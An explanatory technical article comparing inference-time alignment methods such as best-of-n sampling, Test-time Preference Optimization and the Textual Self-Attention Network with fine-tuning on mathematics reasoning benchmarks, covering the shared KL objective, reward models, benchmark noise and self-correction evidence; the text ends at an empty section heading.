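# Inference-time alignment for language model reasoning, compared with fine-tuning

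## What is inference-time alignment, and what is it compared with?

Inference-time alignment methods steer a language model's answers towards a preference or a reward at inference, when the model is answering a question. The model's weights, the numbers set by training, stay fixed. Fine-tuning changes the weights in advance, and the tuned model then answers in one pass. The comparison on reasoning problems, chiefly mathematics and science questions with known answers, matters to anyone who can't afford to train a large model or has no access to its weights. They lose little if a lightly tuned model with some extra computation per question does as well as a heavily tuned one.

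*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) separates inference-time methods that choose among complete answers from those that shift the probabilities of each token, or word fragment, as the model writes. The first group includes best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and returns the one with the highest score, and majority voting, which returns the most common final result. In another approach, the model rewrites its answer based on written criticism.

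"Test-time alignment" is another name for inference-time alignment. "Test-time training" usually means updating the model's weights on the question being answered, which is a small fine-tuning run. But people use the term loosely. Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), for example, call the revision loop in *Test-Time Preference Optimization* "test-time training", although it doesn't change the weights.

### The stages a model has been through

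A claim that some method "matches a tuned model" means little unless the reader knows how both models were trained. Training has four stages, and a given model may have gone through any number of them.

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The resulting base model continues text fluently but answers questions unreliably. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it on example questions with written answers. Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same question, with one marked as better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a separate reward model on those pairs, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate model and raises the likelihood of the better answer relative to the worse one. The last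 stage is reinforcement learning on checkable answers, in which the model attempts a problem and a program checks the result against the answer key and rewards only correct attempts.

Most developers publish only the final model, but *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) released a checkpoint after every training stage, which is why so many inference-time experiments start from that work. All the checkpoints are built on Meta's Llama 3.1 base models. Their scores on two mathematics tests, MATH (competition problems) and GSM8K (school word problems), show what each stage added. The Instruct models are Meta's tuned versions of the same base models.

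| Model | MATH (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B, after SFT | 31.5 | 76.2 |
| Tülu 3 8B, after DPO | 42.0 | 84.3 |
| Tülu 3 8B, after reinforcement learning | 43.7 | 87.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 42.5 | 83.4 |
| Tülu 3 70B, after SFT | 53.7 | 91.1 |
| Tülu 3 70B, after DPO | 62.3 | 93.5 |
| Tülu 3 70B, after reinforcement learning | 63.0 | 93.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 56.4 | 93.7 |

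Inference-time methods usually start from the SFT checkpoint, which has already been trained on 939,344 prompts, about 334,000 of them mathematics. Some 220,000 of the mathematics prompts are synthetic problems with step-by-step solutions by GPT-4o, a stronger model from OpenAI. Li and colleagues call the 70B version "unaligned", which is accurate in the narrow sense that it has had no preference training. Elsewhere the same family of checkpoints is called the "base" model, which is wrong as the term is used here. If a method lifts Tülu 3 SFT to the level of a preference-tuned model, it may have replaced preference training, but not the earlier training on mathematics examples.

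The model on the other side of the comparison is often Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and its history is longer than the name suggests. Meta's report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), describes six rounds of post-training. In each round the developers collected new human preferences, sampled typically 10 to 30 answers per prompt, kept the one their reward model scored highest, fine-tuned on the result and then applied DPO. So the Instruct model differs from Tülu 3 SFT in its supervised data and its reward model as well as in having had preference training at all, and a method that beats it has not isolated the effect of any one of these. (It is also a little ironic that the tuned comparator owes part of its training data to best-of-n sampling.)

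To address this problem, Li and colleagues built a cleaner control. They took Tülu 3 70B SFT, sampled five answers to each prompt in the general-purpose UltraFeedback collection, used a reward model to select the best and worst, and ran DPO on those pairs. The same reward model guided their inference-time method. The two methods therefore share a starting model and a reward, and differ mainly in whether the feedback goes into the weights or the prompt.

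However, the control looks weak for mathematics. Their DPO run raised the score on MATH-500, a 500-problem sample of MATH, only from 61.8% to 63.4%. Lambert and colleagues gained 8.6 points on MATH from DPO on the same checkpoint. The prompts are one likely reason, since the Tülu 3 preference pool includes about 35,000 mathematics problems, while UltraFeedback is a mixture of general instructions. The two teams also used different test settings, so the comparison is rough. Still, DPO models trained from the same checkpoint can evidently perform differently on reasoning tests.

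Models tuned by reinforcement learning need the same care. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) lists ten such models with their starting points. Three began from Qwen2.5-Math, Alibaba's family of mathematics-focused models. The other seven began from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, which had already been through SFT, so their reinforcement learning was a second round of reasoning training.

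### The objective that both approaches share

Preference training, reinforcement learning and many inference-time methods aim at the same mathematical target. Write x for a question, y for a complete answer, p(y|x) for the probability that the original model gives that answer, and r(x, y) for its reward. The task is to find a new distribution over answers, q, that maximises

average reward under q − β · KL(q ‖ p).

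KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(q/p) over answers drawn from q. It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as q puts more weight on answers that the original model rarely gives. The positive number β sets how strongly q is penalized for moving away from the original model. Without the penalty, the best policy would always give the single highest-scoring string, however strange, and reward functions are rarely reliable enough to justify that.

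The solution has a closed form:

π(y|x) = p(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of p(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible answers and makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, take logarithms and rearrange, which gives r = β log(π/p) + β log Z. Put this in place of r in the objective and the terms in p cancel, leaving

β log Z − β · KL(q ‖ π).

The first term does not depend on q. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the maximum is at q = π. The appendix of *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) gives the same argument. The distribution π, usually called the reward-tilted distribution, is the model's own distribution reweighted in favour of high reward.

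Suppose a model has only three candidate answers to a question, with the probabilities and rewards below.

| Answer | Original probability | Reward | Tilted, β = 1 | Tilted, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| C | 0.10 | 2 | 0.34 | 0.66 |

With β = 1, we multiply the three probabilities by e⁰ = 1, e¹ ≈ 2.72 and e² ≈ 7.39. The products are 0.60, 0.82 and 0.74, and dividing each by their sum, Z ≈ 2.15, gives the fourth column. This tilted distribution scores 0.77 on the objective. Leaving the model unchanged scores 0.50, because the average reward is 0.50 and the penalty is zero. Always answering C scores −0.30, because the reward is 2 and the penalty is log(1/0.1) ≈ 2.30. Halving β reduces the penalty for deviating from the original model and raises C's probability to two thirds.

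For a real model, y ranges over every possible text, so nobody can compute Z or sample from π exactly. The two approaches differ in how they approximate π. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) proves that reinforcement learning with this penalty amounts to adjusting the weights until the model's distribution is as close as possible to π. Training therefore stores one approximation, in one set of weights, for all questions. Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, point out that a single approximation has to give up some accuracy on individual questions to do well on average. Their method approximates π separately for each question and gets closer the longer it runs. Madhow, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment*, describe the same two approaches and add that, unlike training, sampling from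 π may require only the ability to request outputs from the original model.

This equivalence applies only when two methods share p, r and β, and all three differ in the comparison of Tülu 3 SFT with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Best-of-n sampling only approximates a tilt, with a β that shrinks as n grows. Revision from written criticism is not guaranteed to approach π. Supervised fine-tuning on solutions from another source has a different objective, and can move a model towards answers that the original model would almost never have produced.

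A tilt multiplies existing probabilities, so an answer with probability zero stays at zero, and a very rare one needs a very large reward or very many samples. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) shows that if the original model produces a good answer with probability at least γ, then (1/γ) · log(1/ε) samples are enough to include at least one with probability 1 − ε. For a model that solves a problem one time in ten, 30 samples give about a 95% chance of a good answer. For one that solves it one time in a thousand, the number is about 3,000. The bound covers only whether the samples include a good answer, and a separate step must identify it.

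### Preference and correctness

Inference-time alignment usually scores answers with a reward model, a separate network that takes a question and an answer and returns a number. Developers commonly train it on human comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. It gives the probability that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 as 1/(1 + exp(r₂ − r₁)), where r₁ and r₂ are the answers' rewards. Under this formula, an answer scored one point higher wins 73% of comparisons, and one scored two points higher wins 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded preferences as likely as possible.

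This procedure does not check whether a solution is correct. People comparing two solutions may reward clear layout, confidence or length, and much of the data is not about reasoning. In the preference set behind Llama 3, 82% of comparisons are general English and 5.9% are "reasoning and tools". Process reward models are closer to the task because they score each step of a solution separately, which helps to locate an error in a long derivation. However, *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) reports evidence that existing process reward models generalise poorly to problems harder than GSM8K and MATH.

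Suppose that in the three-answer example, B is the correct answer and C is a polished mistake that the reward model scores highest. The original model is right 30% of the time. Tilting with β = 1 raises this to 38%, because the tilt also takes probability away from A. Tilting harder, with β = 0.5, lowers accuracy to 27% even though the average reward keeps rising, which is called overoptimisation. If the reward model is replaced with a perfect checker that gives 1 to B and 0 to the others, accuracy is 54% at β = 1 and 76% at β = 0.5, and it keeps rising as β gets smaller.

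Reinforcement learning on checkable answers uses the second kind of reward, because its training problems come with an answer key. At inference there is normally no key, except in cases such as code that has to pass a given set of tests. Inference-time methods for mathematics therefore tend to rely on a learned estimate of correctness or on agreement among samples, and they are compared with models whose training used an answer key. Access to a key has little to do with whether the weights change, and it probably accounts for some of the differences that people attribute to fine-tuning.

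### The tests and the scores

Four tests recur in this literature. GSM8K has 7,473 school word problems for training and 1,319 for testing, according to *LLM Critics Help Catch Bugs in Mathematics* (2024). The 70B models in the first table already exceed 90% on it, which leaves little room to tell methods apart. MATH has 12,500 competition problems, 5,000 of them for testing. MATH-500 is a sample of 500 of those, spread over seven subjects and five difficulty levels. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that researchers at OpenAI introduced MATH-500 to compare feedback on final answers with feedback on each step of a solution.

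The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is much harder and supplies only 30 problems a year. Some researchers therefore pool several years. *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), for example, uses the 90 problems from 2024 to 2026. GPQA contains graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Most papers use its Diamond subset of 198 questions. According to *USA* (2026), two independent experts answered these questions correctly, and skilled non-experts with internet access got them wrong. The human scores usually quoted with the subset are 65% for experts and 34% for non-experts, compared with 25% for guessing. Given how the subset was chosen, those scores more plausibly describe the wider question set.

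Results on these tests are reported as pass@1 or pass@k. Pass@1 is the chance that a single sampled answer is correct, averaged over problems. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k samples is correct. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time has a pass@1 of 10% on it and a pass@30 of 96%. A method that chooses among k samples can score at most pass@k, and it reaches that score only if it picks a correct answer whenever there is one. A poor selector can score below pass@1, so a high pass@k alone does not mean that a user would receive the right answer.

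A score on a finite test is also an estimate. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the test questions as a random sample from a larger population of similar questions. If each of n questions is marked right or wrong, a score s has a standard error of √(s(1 − s)/n). For a score of 70% on 500 questions, this is √(0.7 × 0.3/500) ≈ 0.02, or about 2 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval is roughly 66% to 74%.

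Comparing two models adds uncertainty because both scores have error. If both scores are near 70%, each with a standard error of 2.05 points, and we treat them as independent, the standard error of the difference is √(2.05² + 2.05²) ≈ 2.9 points. The gap must then be nearly 6 points to meet the conventional 95% threshold, so a gap of 3 or 4 points may well be noise.

Pairing the results by problem can make the comparison more precise, because both models faced the same questions and tend to find the same ones hard. The standard error of the gap then depends mainly on how many problems the models disagree on. Suppose one model solves 350 of 500 problems and another solves 367, a gap of 3.4 points. If the second model alone solved 22 problems and the first alone solved 5, the standard error is about 1 point and the difference is convincing. If those counts were 60 and 43, the gap would be the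 same, but the standard error would be about 2 points and the difference would be doubtful.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models and found that, with one answer per problem, the paired standard error is about as large as the standard error of a single model's score. On MATH-500, this means that two models must differ by around 4 points for the difference to be distinguishable from noise, even after pairing. Most of the remaining noise comes from randomness in which answer each model samples, and averaging several answers per problem reduces it. Wang's figures for MATH-500 imply that pairing and averaging many answers per problem would together bring the standard error below 1 point. Few papers on inference-time alignment report enough detail for readers to do this calculation.

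In Li and colleagues' paper, Tülu 3 70B SFT scored 61.8% on MATH-500 and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored 66.4%, so an inference-time method has to make up 4.6 points, or 23 problems. The two scores differ by about one and a half standard errors if treated as independent, and by slightly more than two if paired at Wang's typical noise level. It is not quite certain, then, that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct was better at this test to begin with. The 1.6-point difference between the SFT model and its DPO version is well within the noise.

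Scores from different papers are even harder to compare. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored 56.4% on MATH in Lambert and colleagues' evaluation, which put four worked examples in the prompt, and 66.4% on MATH-500 in Li and colleagues' evaluation, which used none. This 10-point difference is larger than any gap between training stages at that size.

Each AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, and a score near 50% has a standard error of 9 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, and found that pass@1 on such small tests shifted by 5 to 15 points. They recommend averaging at least ten runs. In the *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025), one 70-billion-parameter reasoning model's scores on the 30 problems of AIME 2025 ranged from 30% to 70% across repeated runs.

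## How does a model improve an answer from written feedback?

A language model's answer depends on its prompt as well as its weights, so adding criticism of an earlier attempt to the prompt can change the next attempt. The main advantage of written feedback is that the right hint may make the model likely to give an answer it almost never gives to the question alone. Plain sampling may need thousands of attempts at a problem the model rarely solves, but a handful may be enough if the prompt describes the mistake the model usually makes. Getting the right hint is difficult because the critic is often the same model that made the mistake.

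### Test-time Preference Optimization

Li and colleagues released Test-time Preference Optimization (TPO) in January 2025 and presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning that year. TPO uses a language model to write answers and a reward model to score them.

1. The language model samples N answers.
2. The reward model scores them, and the program stores every answer with its score.
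3. The program takes the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers in the store and labels them "chosen" and "rejected".
4. The language model reads the question and both answers, then writes an account of their strengths and weaknesses and of why one beat the other. Li and colleagues call this text the "textual loss".
5. The language model turns that account into instructions for improving the chosen answer, the "textual gradient".
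6. Following the instructions, the language model writes N new answers. The reward model scores them and the program adds them to the store.
7. Steps 3 to 6 repeat until there have been D rounds. The program then returns the highest-scoring answer in the store.

For their benchmark tests, Li and colleagues normally set N = 5 answers per batch and D = 2 rounds of feedback. The model writes 5 answers at the start and 5 more in each round, or 15 in total. It also writes one criticism and one set of instructions per round, which brings the number of model calls to 19. In general, there are N(D + 1) answers and N(D + 1) + 2D calls. The model can write the N answers in a batch in parallel, but each round has to wait for the one before. With D = 0, the method is best-of-n sampling.

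The language model receives very little information from the reward model. The prompt in step 4 contains the two answers and their labels but not their scores, so it doesn't show how much higher one answer scored than the other. The reward model also provides no reasons for its scores, so the language model has to generate its own explanation, which may be wrong even when the preference is right.

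In one of Li and colleagues' published examples, a question about finding water in the desert, the chosen answer described five methods and the rejected one mentioned two. The criticism praised the chosen answer for being comprehensive, and the instructions were to add case studies, limitations, practical tips and references. The feedback on questions about motion sickness and ideal weight also mostly called for more content. Such advice may well raise the score from a reward model trained on human preferences, but it is less useful for a derivation with a sign error, because the error has to be found before it can be corrected.

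TPO also needs a model that follows instructions well. When Li and colleagues tried it on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a smaller relative of the 70B model, the average reward on conversational prompts fell from round to round. A base model would be even less suitable. Because TPO depends on earlier training in following instructions, it can replace preference training at most.

### Where the comparison with gradient descent fails

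The words "loss" and "gradient" come from *TextGrad* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024), a software framework for improving prompts, code and other text through comments from language models. Li and colleagues took TextGrad's prompts for steps 5 and 6 unchanged and wrote their own for step 4. TextGrad can improve either a prompt meant for many questions or a solution to one question, while TPO does only the second.

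In ordinary training, the loss L(θ) is a number that depends on the weights θ, and its gradient ∇L(θ) measures how the loss responds to a small change in each weight. Gradient descent replaces θ with θ − α∇L(θ), where α is the step size. A small enough step changes the loss by about −α‖∇L(θ)‖², so it lowers the loss unless the gradient is zero.

TPO has no equivalent of this argument. It does not differentiate the reward model or use a step size, and the language model may misdiagnose the problem or fail to follow its own instructions. Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe gradients "as a metaphor" for written feedback. They consider the lack of differentiation an advantage, because the score can then come from any source, such as unit tests or a chemistry simulator.

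TPO does have a weaker guarantee. The highest score in the store can't fall from one round to the next, because the program never deletes an answer. Best-of-n sampling has the same guarantee as n grows, and the guarantee covers the reward, not correctness. The new answers may still be worse on average than the old ones, as they were for the 8B model.

Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, tested whether written feedback works like a gradient. They used feedback on training questions to rewrite a general prompt for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then measured accuracy on GPQA Diamond, on puzzles about truth-tellers and liars, and on arithmetic with invented operators. In some runs they gave the feedback step wrong answer keys. If feedback worked like a gradient, the wrong keys would push the prompt in the wrong direction and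 accuracy should drop. They found no significant drop on any of the three tests. Leaving out the answer key lowered accuracy on the puzzles, but only when each new prompt replaced the old one without a check on separate questions.

Melcer and colleagues think that the feedback mostly produces general advice, such as to reason step by step, and rarely lessons from particular questions. One of their best prompts for the puzzles included the false claim that "unknown" was never the right answer. This raised accuracy because the model had been answering "unknown" too often.

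Their results may not carry over to TPO, which revises one answer at a time and so depends more on the details. They also used a single model, and even their larger comparisons, with 30 runs per condition, had only a 79% chance of detecting a large effect. The equivalent experiment for TPO would be to swap the "chosen" and "rejected" labels. Li and colleagues made a milder change, removing the rejected answer so that the model criticised and revised only the best answer so far. For the SFT model, the average reward still rose, but by less than with the full method from the second round on. For models that already had preference training, revision without a rejected answer added little. Contrasting two answers therefore seems to help, at least in raising the reward.

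### Textual Self-Attention Network

TPO shows the language model only two answers in each round, so it can lose a good idea in the second-best answer. Mo, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Self-Attention Network*, try to combine several good answers instead. Their method, TSAN, also begins by sampling and scoring N answers. Each round then has these steps:

1. The program joins the k highest-scoring answers into one numbered text.
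2. The language model reads the question and this text, and writes an analysis of how relevant and accurate each answer is.
3. Using the analysis, it writes a single new answer that is meant to combine the strengths of the others.
4. It criticises the new answer, turns the criticism into instructions with TextGrad's prompt, and writes M rewrites.
5. The reward model scores the combined answer and the rewrites, and the program adds them to the store.

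After T rounds, the program returns the highest-scoring answer. The standard settings are k = 4, M = 4 and T = 3. If the method starts from four samples, it produces 19 answers, four at the start and five in each round. Each round takes eight model calls, one each for the analysis, the combined answer, the criticism and the instructions, and four for the rewrites. Including the four starting samples, the total is 28 calls, compared with 19 for TPO's two rounds.

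In step 4, the model also proposes changes to the prompts for steps 2 and 3, which would adapt the procedure to the question. However, Mo and colleagues' pseudocode updates only the answers.

TSAN's name refers to self-attention, which transformers, the standard kind of language model, use to move information between tokens. Each token has a query, a key and a value, which are all lists of numbers. To update a token, the network multiplies its query with every key to measure how well they match, converts the results into positive weights w₁, w₂, … that add up to one, and outputs the weighted sum of the values, w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …. In TSAN, the user's question is the query, the top k answers are both the keys and the values, and the written analysis replaces the weights.

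In outline, both procedures compare several items with a query and then form one output that should draw most on the best matches. Separating the comparison from the combination is the main difference between TSAN and TPO.

Otherwise, TSAN resembles a transformer only in its terminology. It doesn't multiply values by weights or add up the results. In one published example, the model gave its four candidates weights of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4, but these add up to 2.5 rather than 1, and nothing ensured that the next step followed them. A transformer derives keys and values separately, with different learned weights, whereas TSAN uses one text for both. TSAN's M "attention heads" are M samples from the same prompt, which are then compared to find the one with the highest score. A transformer's heads have different learned weights, and the network combines their outputs. The most important difference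 is that a transformer learns in training which items to attend to, while TSAN relies on the model's existing ability to tell a good answer from a bad one.

### One problem through both methods

The answers and scores in this example are invented. A shop raises the price of a coat by 20% and later cuts the new price by 20%. The coat now costs £48. What did it cost originally? The correct answer is £50, since 50 × 1.2 × 0.8 = 48. Suppose the model samples three answers and two reward models rank them differently.

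| Answer | Solution | Result | Score, reward model 1 | Score, reward model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Writes 1.2 × 0.8 × p = 48 and solves for p | £50 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| B | Explains in polished prose that equal rises and cuts cancel out | £48 | −1.0 | 2.0 |
| C | Writes only "48/0.8 = 60, 60/1.2 = 50" | £50 | 0.5 | −1.5 |

With reward model 1, TPO compares A with B. The language model is given a correct solution labelled as the better one, so it can easily explain that B wrongly calculated both percentages from the same amount. It might then write instructions to keep the equation and check the result by working forwards, from £50 to £60 to £48. The new answers will probably be right, but A already had the highest score, so best-of-n sampling would have returned £50 without any feedback. Written feedback can raise accuracy only if the first samples are all wrong or the reward model has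 ranked them badly. Otherwise, it can improve only the presentation.

Reward model 2 scores B, the fluent wrong answer, above C, the clumsy correct one. TPO then prompts the language model to compare the two, with B labelled as the better answer. If the model follows that label, it will praise B's clear explanation, criticise C for its bare arithmetic, and write instructions to explain the principle more fully. The revisions will probably be several more polished versions of the £48 answer. The prompt never includes answer A, which could have exposed the mistake. The model might instead check B's answer and find that £48 goes up to £57.60 and then down to £46.08. It could then switch to £50, but the program will return this corrected answer only if it scores higher than every £48 answer in the store.

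With k = 3, TSAN would show the model all three answers. Two of them agree on £50, and B isn't labelled as the best, so the analysis is more likely to catch the error. The combined answer might include A's equation and an explanation as clear as B's. But the reward model makes the final choice here too, and reward model 2 could still choose B.

Mo and colleagues' mathematics example is the sum 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100, which equals −50. Three of the four candidate solutions were correct, and the fourth gave −89. The analysis criticised one of the correct solutions for assuming that every pair of terms contributes −1, which is true. The later feedback was to discuss why pairing works and what misconceptions might arise. All four rewrites kept −50 as the result, but one added a garbled "check" that gave a different number, and another added a long passage of muddled counting.

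In another of their examples, a multiple-choice question about cloud networking, three of the four candidate answers were correct. The analysis rated the relevance of the wrong answer "high" and the relevance of two correct ones "medium" and "low", but the combined answer was still right. If the candidates appear in order of reward, as the method specifies, the reward model had also ranked the wrong answer first. A majority vote among the first four answers would have given the right answer to both questions with no further calls. Two examples are too few to show how often the analysis goes wrong, but Mo and colleagues chose them to demonstrate the method.

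### Can a model correct its own reasoning?

Researchers have long disagreed about whether a model can find its own mistakes. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) asked models to answer a question, review the answer, and answer again with the review in the prompt. The models received no outside information about whether they were right. On GSM8K, accuracy changed as follows.

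| Model | First answer (%) | After one review (%) | After two reviews (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-4 | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 91.5 | 88.0 | 90.0 |
| Llama-2-70b-chat | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |

The drops in accuracy for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4-Turbo are small enough to be noise. GPT-4's drop of 6.5 points is about two and a half standard errors on a sample of 200 questions, and Llama 2's is far too large to be chance. GPT-3.5 kept its original answer about three quarters of the time. When it changed its answer, it was more likely to make a correct answer wrong than to fix a wrong one. Huang and colleagues conclude that models could not judge whether their own reasoning was correct. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) also found that models were weak at finding mistakes but could fix them when given their location. All these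 models are old and weak by the standards of 2026, so the size of the drops is weak evidence about current ones.

Huang and colleagues also explained why earlier studies had reported success. Some had used the answer key to decide when to stop, so the model revised only its wrong answers. This raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K from 75.9% to 84.3%. Other studies had not compared methods using the same number of answers. A debate among copies of GPT-3.5 reached 83.0% with nine answers, but a majority vote over nine independent answers reached 88.2%. In a writing task, the feedback had contained fuller instructions than the original question, and putting those instructions in the question worked better than revising the answer.

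In TPO and TSAN, the reward model arguably supplies the missing outside information, since it has its own training data. It need not be large. In one of Li and colleagues' set-ups, an 8-billion-parameter reward model scored the answers of a 70-billion-parameter language model. Like the answer key in the earlier studies, the reward model can prevent a bad revision from replacing a good answer, though less reliably.

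A simple model shows how reliable it has to be. Let a be the chance that the first answer is correct, b the chance that revision spoils a correct answer, and f the chance that revision fixes a wrong one. If the revised answer always replaces the first, accuracy changes by

(1 − a)f − ab.

Now let a reward model choose between the two answers and suppose that, when exactly one is correct, it picks that one with probability q. The change becomes

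q(1 − a)f − (1 − q)ab.

Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly (a = 0.6), and revision spoils 20% of its correct answers and fixes 20% of its wrong ones (b = f = 0.2). Without a reward model to choose between the original and revised answers, accuracy falls to 56%. If a reward model picks the correct answer 70% of the time when only one of the two is correct (q = 0.7), accuracy rises to 62%. A perfect selector would raise it to 68%. Revision breaks even at q = 0.6. If the model's initial accuracy is 90% and b and f stay the same, the break-even point rises to q = 0.9. A stronger model therefore needs a more accurate reward model, unless it also spoils fewer of its correct answers.

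The reply holds for selection, but selection works just as well on fresh samples. Written criticism justifies its extra calls only if it makes a correct answer more likely than trying again would. When the criticism is written, the reward model contributes only the choice of answers and, in TPO, two labels. *How to Auto-optimize Prompts for Domain Tasks* (2025) notes that in methods based on textual gradients, the model that writes the feedback is typically stronger than the one it helps. In TPO the same model writes the feedback and uses it, so there is no stronger model that could add new information.

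Later work has narrowed the objection but not refuted it. *Large Language Models Can Self-Correct with Key Condition Verification* (2024) presents a way of prompting models to find and fix wrong answers without outside feedback. The test problems averaged only 52 words and usually had a number or a name as the answer. Some problems of this kind are much easier to check than to solve. For example, a reader can check that the coat cost £50 by applying the two price changes and seeing whether the result is £48, but there is no such shortcut for checking a long proof.

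Yuksekgonul and colleagues' results also suggest that outside information helps. On hard programming problems, where the feedback included test results, TextGrad raised GPT-4o's success rate from 23% to 36%. On GPQA, where there were no such tests, it raised the score from 51% to 55%, a gain of about one standard error for a test the size of the Diamond subset.

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is more favourable to revision guided by a reward model. On MATH-500, two rounds of TPO raised Tülu 3 70B SFT's score by 8 to 9 points, and TSAN also produced gains. Mo and colleagues report that TSAN improved Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which got worse under TPO. They suggest that a weak model can compare concrete answers more easily than it can act on abstract criticism. But they measured reward on conversational prompts, which does not show that the model reasoned better. And if they plotted the reward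 of the best stored answer rather than the new ones, the curve could not have fallen even if the new answers got worse.

It is still unclear how much of the improvement in mathematics comes from the written feedback. On general prompts, a GPT-4 judge preferred an answer chosen from 15 TPO answers to the best of 60 ordinary samples in 57.5% of comparisons. Neither Li and colleagues nor Mo and colleagues report a similar comparison for mathematics, against either best-of-n sampling or a majority vote over the same number of answers.

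## How many rounds of feedback does it take to match a tuned model?

TPO reports that Tülu 3 70B SFT matches a tuned model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, after two rounds of feedback, and TSAN reports that it takes three. In both comparisons, the SFT model writes at least 15 answers to each question, while the tuned model writes one. There is good evidence that TPO makes the SFT model more accurate on MATH-500, but it is much less clear that the written feedback is responsible, because a reward model also picks the best of all those answers, and this selection can improve accuracy without feedback.

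### Two rounds of TPO

Li and colleagues tested TPO on MATH-500 with two reward models, FsfairX and Tülu 3 RM. They also used FsfairX to choose the training pairs for their DPO control. Mistral-Small is a preference-tuned model with 22 billion parameters.

| Model | Rounds | Answers per question | MATH-500 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 70B SFT | 0 | 1 | 61.8 |
| Tülu 3 70B SFT after DPO | 0 | 1 | 63.4 |
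| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 0 | 1 | 66.4 |
| Tülu 3 70B SFT with TPO (Tülu 3 RM) | 2 | 15 | 70.0 |
| Tülu 3 70B SFT with TPO (FsfairX) | 2 | 15 | 71.2 |
| Tülu 3 70B SFT with TPO (FsfairX) | 5 | 120 | 71.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct with TPO (FsfairX) | 2 | 15 | 71.6 |
| Mistral-Small | 0 | 1 | 57.6 |
| Mistral-Small with TPO (FsfairX) | 2 | 15 | 62.2 |

Li and colleagues repeated the 71.8% figure on their poster at the International Conference on Machine Learning. In the published abstract, they kept the claim that the SFT model can surpass the Instruct model after "only a few" steps.

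With FsfairX, two rounds raised the SFT model's score by 47 problems out of 500. That is about 3.2 standard errors if we treat the two scores as independent, so the gain is very unlikely to be chance. The SFT model then led the DPO model by 2.6 standard errors, but it led Instruct by only 1.6, or 1.2 with Tülu 3 RM. Pairing the results by problem would raise the 1.6 to about 2.3 at the typical noise level for this test, but the published scores don't show which problems each model solved. TPO very probably brought the SFT model level with Instruct and may have put it ahead.

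Li and colleagues chose two rounds based on reward, not accuracy. The average reward rose most in the first round and by less in each later one. After two rounds, the SFT model's answers scored about as high as the DPO and Instruct models' answers, or higher. The paper doesn't report MATH-500 accuracy after one round or after zero rounds, which amounts to best-of-5 sampling. Two rounds were enough in this test, but one or none might also have been.

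Increasing the number of rounds from two to five, along with raising the batch size to 20, made no measurable difference. The model wrote eight times as many answers but solved only three more problems. Because the number of rounds and the batch size changed together, the result doesn't separate their effects.

Rounds and batch size can partly replace each other. On conversational prompts, Li and colleagues reached a similar average reward with two rounds in batches of 15, three rounds in batches of 10, or four rounds in batches of 5. Those settings produce 45, 40 and 25 answers respectively, so using more rounds with smaller batches took fewer answers, although each extra round adds to the wait. Nobody has repeated this comparison for accuracy in mathematics.

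The number of rounds needed also depends on the test. In AlpacaEval 2, a judge model compares answers to general instructions with reference answers. Two rounds raised the SFT model's win rate from 16.8% to 40.5%, past Instruct's 34.9%. But judges tend to favour long answers, and after a correction for length the win rate rose only from 27.8% to 33.0%, short of Instruct's 36.9%. The five-round setting did pass Instruct on this measure, at 37.8%. Much of the gain on general instructions therefore came from longer answers. Length should matter less on MATH-500, where only the final result counts.

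Anyone who can run TPO on the SFT model can also run it on Instruct. When Li and colleagues did so, Instruct's score rose to 71.6%, two problems ahead of the SFT model with TPO. The models had been 23 problems apart before TPO, so running it on both nearly closed the gap. TPO may have made up for what the SFT model lacked. Or both models may have reached the limit of what this reward model can distinguish, which would also explain why 120 answers did little better than 15.

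### Three rounds of TSAN

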